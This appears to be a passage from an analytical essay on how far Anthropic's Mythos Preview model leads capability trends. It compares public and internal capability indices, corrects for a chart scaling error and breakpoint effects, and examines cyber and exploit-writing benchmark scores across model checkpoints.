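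The result hardly depends on where Anthropic's line begins. Starting it at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model, lowers the line by only 0.1 points on that date.

The next table measures the same public ECI scores against both lines.

| Model and score | Lead over all developers' trend | Lead over Anthropic's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, rebuilt (160.35) | 0.7 months | 4.2 months |
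| Mythos Preview, rebuilt with other benchmarks (161.5) | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Mythos Preview, converted from the AECI (161) | 1.3 months | 4.8 months |
| Opus 4.7 (155.93) | −3.3 months | 0.1 months |
| Fable 5 (162.48) | 0.4 months | 4.0 months |

The leads in the middle column are about 0.3 months shorter than Point Estimate's because Epoch AI's September line also includes models released after Mythos Preview.

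The estimates differ almost entirely because some compare the model with Anthropic's own trend and others with the trend for all developers. Anthropic had been behind its rivals and was catching up. Opus 4.5 was 3.7 months behind the all-developer trend when it came out in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was 1.8 months behind in February. When a company that has been behind releases a model slightly better than its rivals' best, that model is far above the company's own trend.

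Mythos Preview's score on the 2026 USAMO, a mathematics competition for US school students, is another example. It scored 97.6%. Point Estimate called this a very large improvement over earlier Anthropic models but a small one over GPT-5.4, which had scored 95% in March.

Commentators disagreed about which comparison to use. Point Estimate argued that only a comparison with other companies' models can identify a real acceleration, while Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, considered a comparison within the Claude family correct. The Claude comparison is better for judging whether Anthropic's own research has sped up. The all-developer trend is better for judging whether the world has an unexpectedly capable model, because a company that is only catching up with its competitors won't appear to be ahead.

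### Internal benchmarks

The choice between internal and public benchmarks seems to matter little when the comparison group is the same. Against Anthropic's own trend, the two rebuilt public scores give estimates of 4.2 and 5.2 months, and the AECI gives 5.1.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd explained the dispute differently. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, while mathematics has more influence at the upper end of Epoch AI's index. He gave Anthropic's index more weight because he considered agentic coding more important for AI that speeds up AI research.

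He may be right about the contents of the index, but outsiders can't check most of them. The rebuilt scores can't fully settle the question either, because they rely on results that Anthropic chose to report. Epoch AI's later score for Fable 5, which puts the model four months ahead of Anthropic's trend, is somewhat better evidence because it doesn't require a reconstruction.

Todd also looked at METR's task lengths and expected Mythos Preview to complete tasks of about six hours with 80% reliability. That would also be about six months of progress in two months. His forecast came from the AECI, so it was not separate evidence of a jump. The AECI had tracked task length very closely for earlier models, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used that relationship to predict 5.5 hours.

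### The scaling error

Anthropic's first AECI chart contained a mistake. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 points. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic accidentally gave that value to the improved October 2024 version, which has the same name. Anthropic corrected the error in the Opus 4.7 system card.

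Todd had heard that the error made Anthropic's numbers too high, and that an estimate of about 161 points for Mythos Preview on the public scale was therefore also slightly too high. A lower estimate would bring the model closer to the all-developer trend.

The error had much less effect on the lead over Anthropic's own trend, because shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a lead in months. The slope of Anthropic's trend up to Opus 4.6 fell from 15.7 points a year on the first chart to 13.6 on the corrected one, which would fit an original scale stretched by about 15%. If so, Mythos Preview's gap above the line shrank in the same proportion. A regression like Point Estimate's also corrects for a uniform shift or stretch. The error mainly affects people who read a value off Anthropic's chart and treat it as a public ECI score.

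### How the breakpoint changes the slope ratio

In the original system card, Anthropic reported the jump as a change in slope, not as a lead. It split its trend into an early and a late part, fitted a line to each, and divided the late slope by the early one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview was used as the break.

The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

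A single jump can produce both ratios. Suppose all the earlier models are on the trend line and the new one, released T months after the break, is L months ahead. The new model represents T + L months of progress at the old rate, achieved in T months, so

slope ratio = (T + L) / T = 1 + L/T.

Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6. With a lead of five months, the ratio is 1 + 5/2 = 3.5.

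Opus 4.5 came out 4.4 months before Mythos Preview. If the break is at Opus 4.5, the late line also has to fit Opus 4.6, which pulls it down towards the old trend. If Opus 4.6 is exactly on that trend, a least-squares line that starts on the trend at Opus 4.5 is about 1.9 times as steep as the trend. The lead is five months in both cases, and only the breakpoint differs.

The ratio also depends on the release schedule. If Opus 4.6 had come out a month later and still been on the trend, the ratio with the break at that model would have been 6. So when only one model comes after the break, a large ratio is weak evidence of a lasting change in pace. Anthropic acknowledged that it had few data points and large error bars, and that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

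One commentator used the highest ratio, 4.28, to conclude that Anthropic had made over eight months of progress in two, since multiplying the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by 4.28 gives 8.6 months. The same commentator read the two models' scores off the chart as about 153 and 161, a gain of eight points that would have taken roughly six months at the old pace. The results differ because two months at 67.4 points a year would add about 11 points. The commentator suggested that the chart readings might be wrong.

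The commentator also qualified the claim by saying that Mythos Preview was likely to be an outlier, that Anthropic could easily have announced it much earlier or later, and that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

Months of progress also differ from months ahead because they include the time that passed. Todd described the jump as about six months of progress in two. Subtracting those two months leaves a gain of about four months on the old schedule. The same subtraction reduces the claim of 8.6 months of progress to a gain of 6.6 months. These gains are on either side of the 5.1-month lead over the fitted line, so the claims about progress are closer to the estimate of months ahead than they seem.

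### What later Claude models added

Opus 4.7 was one point above the same AECI line, a lead of about 0.9 months. Anthropic considered this within the normal range. Zvi took it as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its larger size. He also suspected that Anthropic had evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models.

Anthropic hasn't said how large the model is. Todd noted that it cost about five times as much, which suggests that it is about five times larger. He thought the two most plausible explanations for the jump were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute. Neither would make the trend permanently faster.

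The next models' scores were consistent with a one-time jump. For Opus 4.8's May system card, Anthropic calculated AECI scores from a smaller set of 11 evaluations. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, Opus 4.7 154.1 and Mythos Preview 158.3. Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 by 1.4 points in six weeks, close to the 1.6 points the old slope predicts.

Mythos 5 scored 161.29 in June, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview on the same version of the index. At the old slope, the index would have risen 2.3 points in the nine weeks between the two models, so Mythos 5 had almost the same lead as its predecessor. Anthropic concluded that its progress was continuing at the old rate from the higher level set by Mythos Preview.

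In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the trend line. It scored 162.1, which Anthropic considered statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. Anthropic saw no sign of a further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

Each system card recalculates the entire index, so scores from different cards can't be safely compared. Mythos Preview's drop from about 161 on the first chart to 158.91 in June doesn't mean its lead shrank by two points.

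### Under one month or seven on cyber skills

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

A month earlier, Point Estimate had reported pooled leads of 0.75 and 1.36 months. Even its 90th percentile for Mythos Preview, 2.6 months, is below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval. If both ranges are roughly right, chance can't easily explain the difference, so the two analyses must have measured different things.

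Epoch AI's estimate mostly concerns exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding new flaws is a separate skill. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code, so it looked at real discoveries instead. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

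However, Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the flaws Mythos Preview did with the same budget. On curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found just one low-severity vulnerability. For these reasons, the seven-month lead shouldn't be applied to vulnerability discovery.

### The early and April checkpoints

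Testers used two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions of the model saved during training. One was an early internal version, and the other was the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is for the April version.

Point Estimate's result mostly describes an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic reported that outside testers had used an early snapshot for their cyber evaluations, and Epoch AI labelled Microsoft's CTI-REALM result as coming from that snapshot. Point Estimate drew trend charts for six cyber tests. Five came from AISI's first tests and Microsoft's, and the sixth was CyberGym, for which Anthropic supplied the score.

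AISI's later tests show a substantial difference between the versions. The April version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the early one. It also finished Cooling Tower, a harder simulated attack that no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. But these counts can't be converted into months.

According to Epoch AI, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 on the Cyber-ECI, where GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. If the two were equal, the early version would have been about three and a half months ahead, since its assumed release date was half a month earlier. By this rough estimate, using the April checkpoint instead of the early version would account for about half of the seven-month lead.

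GPT-5.5 provides another check because it didn't have this checkpoint problem. Its estimated lead was about 1.6 months longer in Epoch AI's analysis than in Point Estimate's, while Mythos Preview's was more than six months longer. The change in method and benchmarks therefore seems to have had a moderate effect on GPT-5.5's estimate, and a better checkpoint probably explains much of the extra increase for Mythos Preview. This comparison is rough because the intervals are wide.

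### New benchmarks for writing exploits

ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the two harder benchmarks released after the announcement, also affected the estimates. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full exploit.

Anthropic's published results for Opus 4.8 show how much the estimate depends on the choice of test. The last column gives the ratio of Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.8's gain over Opus 4.7, both measured in logits. This ratio doesn't depend on how quickly scores rise on each benchmark.

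| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of points | 22.9% | 34.1% | 61.9% | 2.1 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% | 1.6 |
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% | 0.9 |

On CyberGym, Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.8 by slightly less than Opus 4.8 was ahead of Opus 4.7. On ExploitBench, it was ahead by twice as much. The results may differ because CyberGym scores were already too close to the maximum to show a larger lead, or because Mythos Preview had improved more at writing exploits than at the skills CyberGym measures.

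There is good evidence that CyberGym was nearly saturated. In April, Anthropic considered it more reflective of a model's ability than capture-the-flag challenges, but by July it had dropped CyberGym as saturated. This weakens the case for a lead close to zero, which relied heavily on CyberGym.

Public scores can show that the new benchmarks favoured Mythos Preview, but a ratio of gains doesn't show how many months they added to its lead. Measuring that would require refitting the Cyber-ECI without ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The lead would probably fall, because Epoch AI lists both among the main sources of the improvement it found, along with AISI's simulated attacks and SCONE-bench.

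### The index and the trend window

Part of the difference may come from using an index instead of a median, but this is hard to separate from the effect of the new benchmarks, which only an index could include so soon. Applying both methods to the older benchmarks alone would isolate the effect of the method, and most of the scores needed are public.

The two analyses also used different trend windows. Epoch AI measured the lead from the trend since early 2025, while Point Estimate used each benchmark's records from before Mythos Preview. If progress has sped up, a recent window gives a steeper line and usually a shorter lead, as it did with the last four records on the invented benchmark. The window is therefore unlikely to explain why Epoch AI's estimate was so much higher, and may have reduced it. The exact effect can't be calculated from the published leads because each analyst reported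 the result for only one window.

Refitting public scores can't fully measure the effect of the checkpoint. That would require results for both versions on the same new benchmarks, and only testers with access to the early version could produce the missing ones. If Anthropic finished the early version weeks before 7 April, dating it to the announcement also understated its lead.
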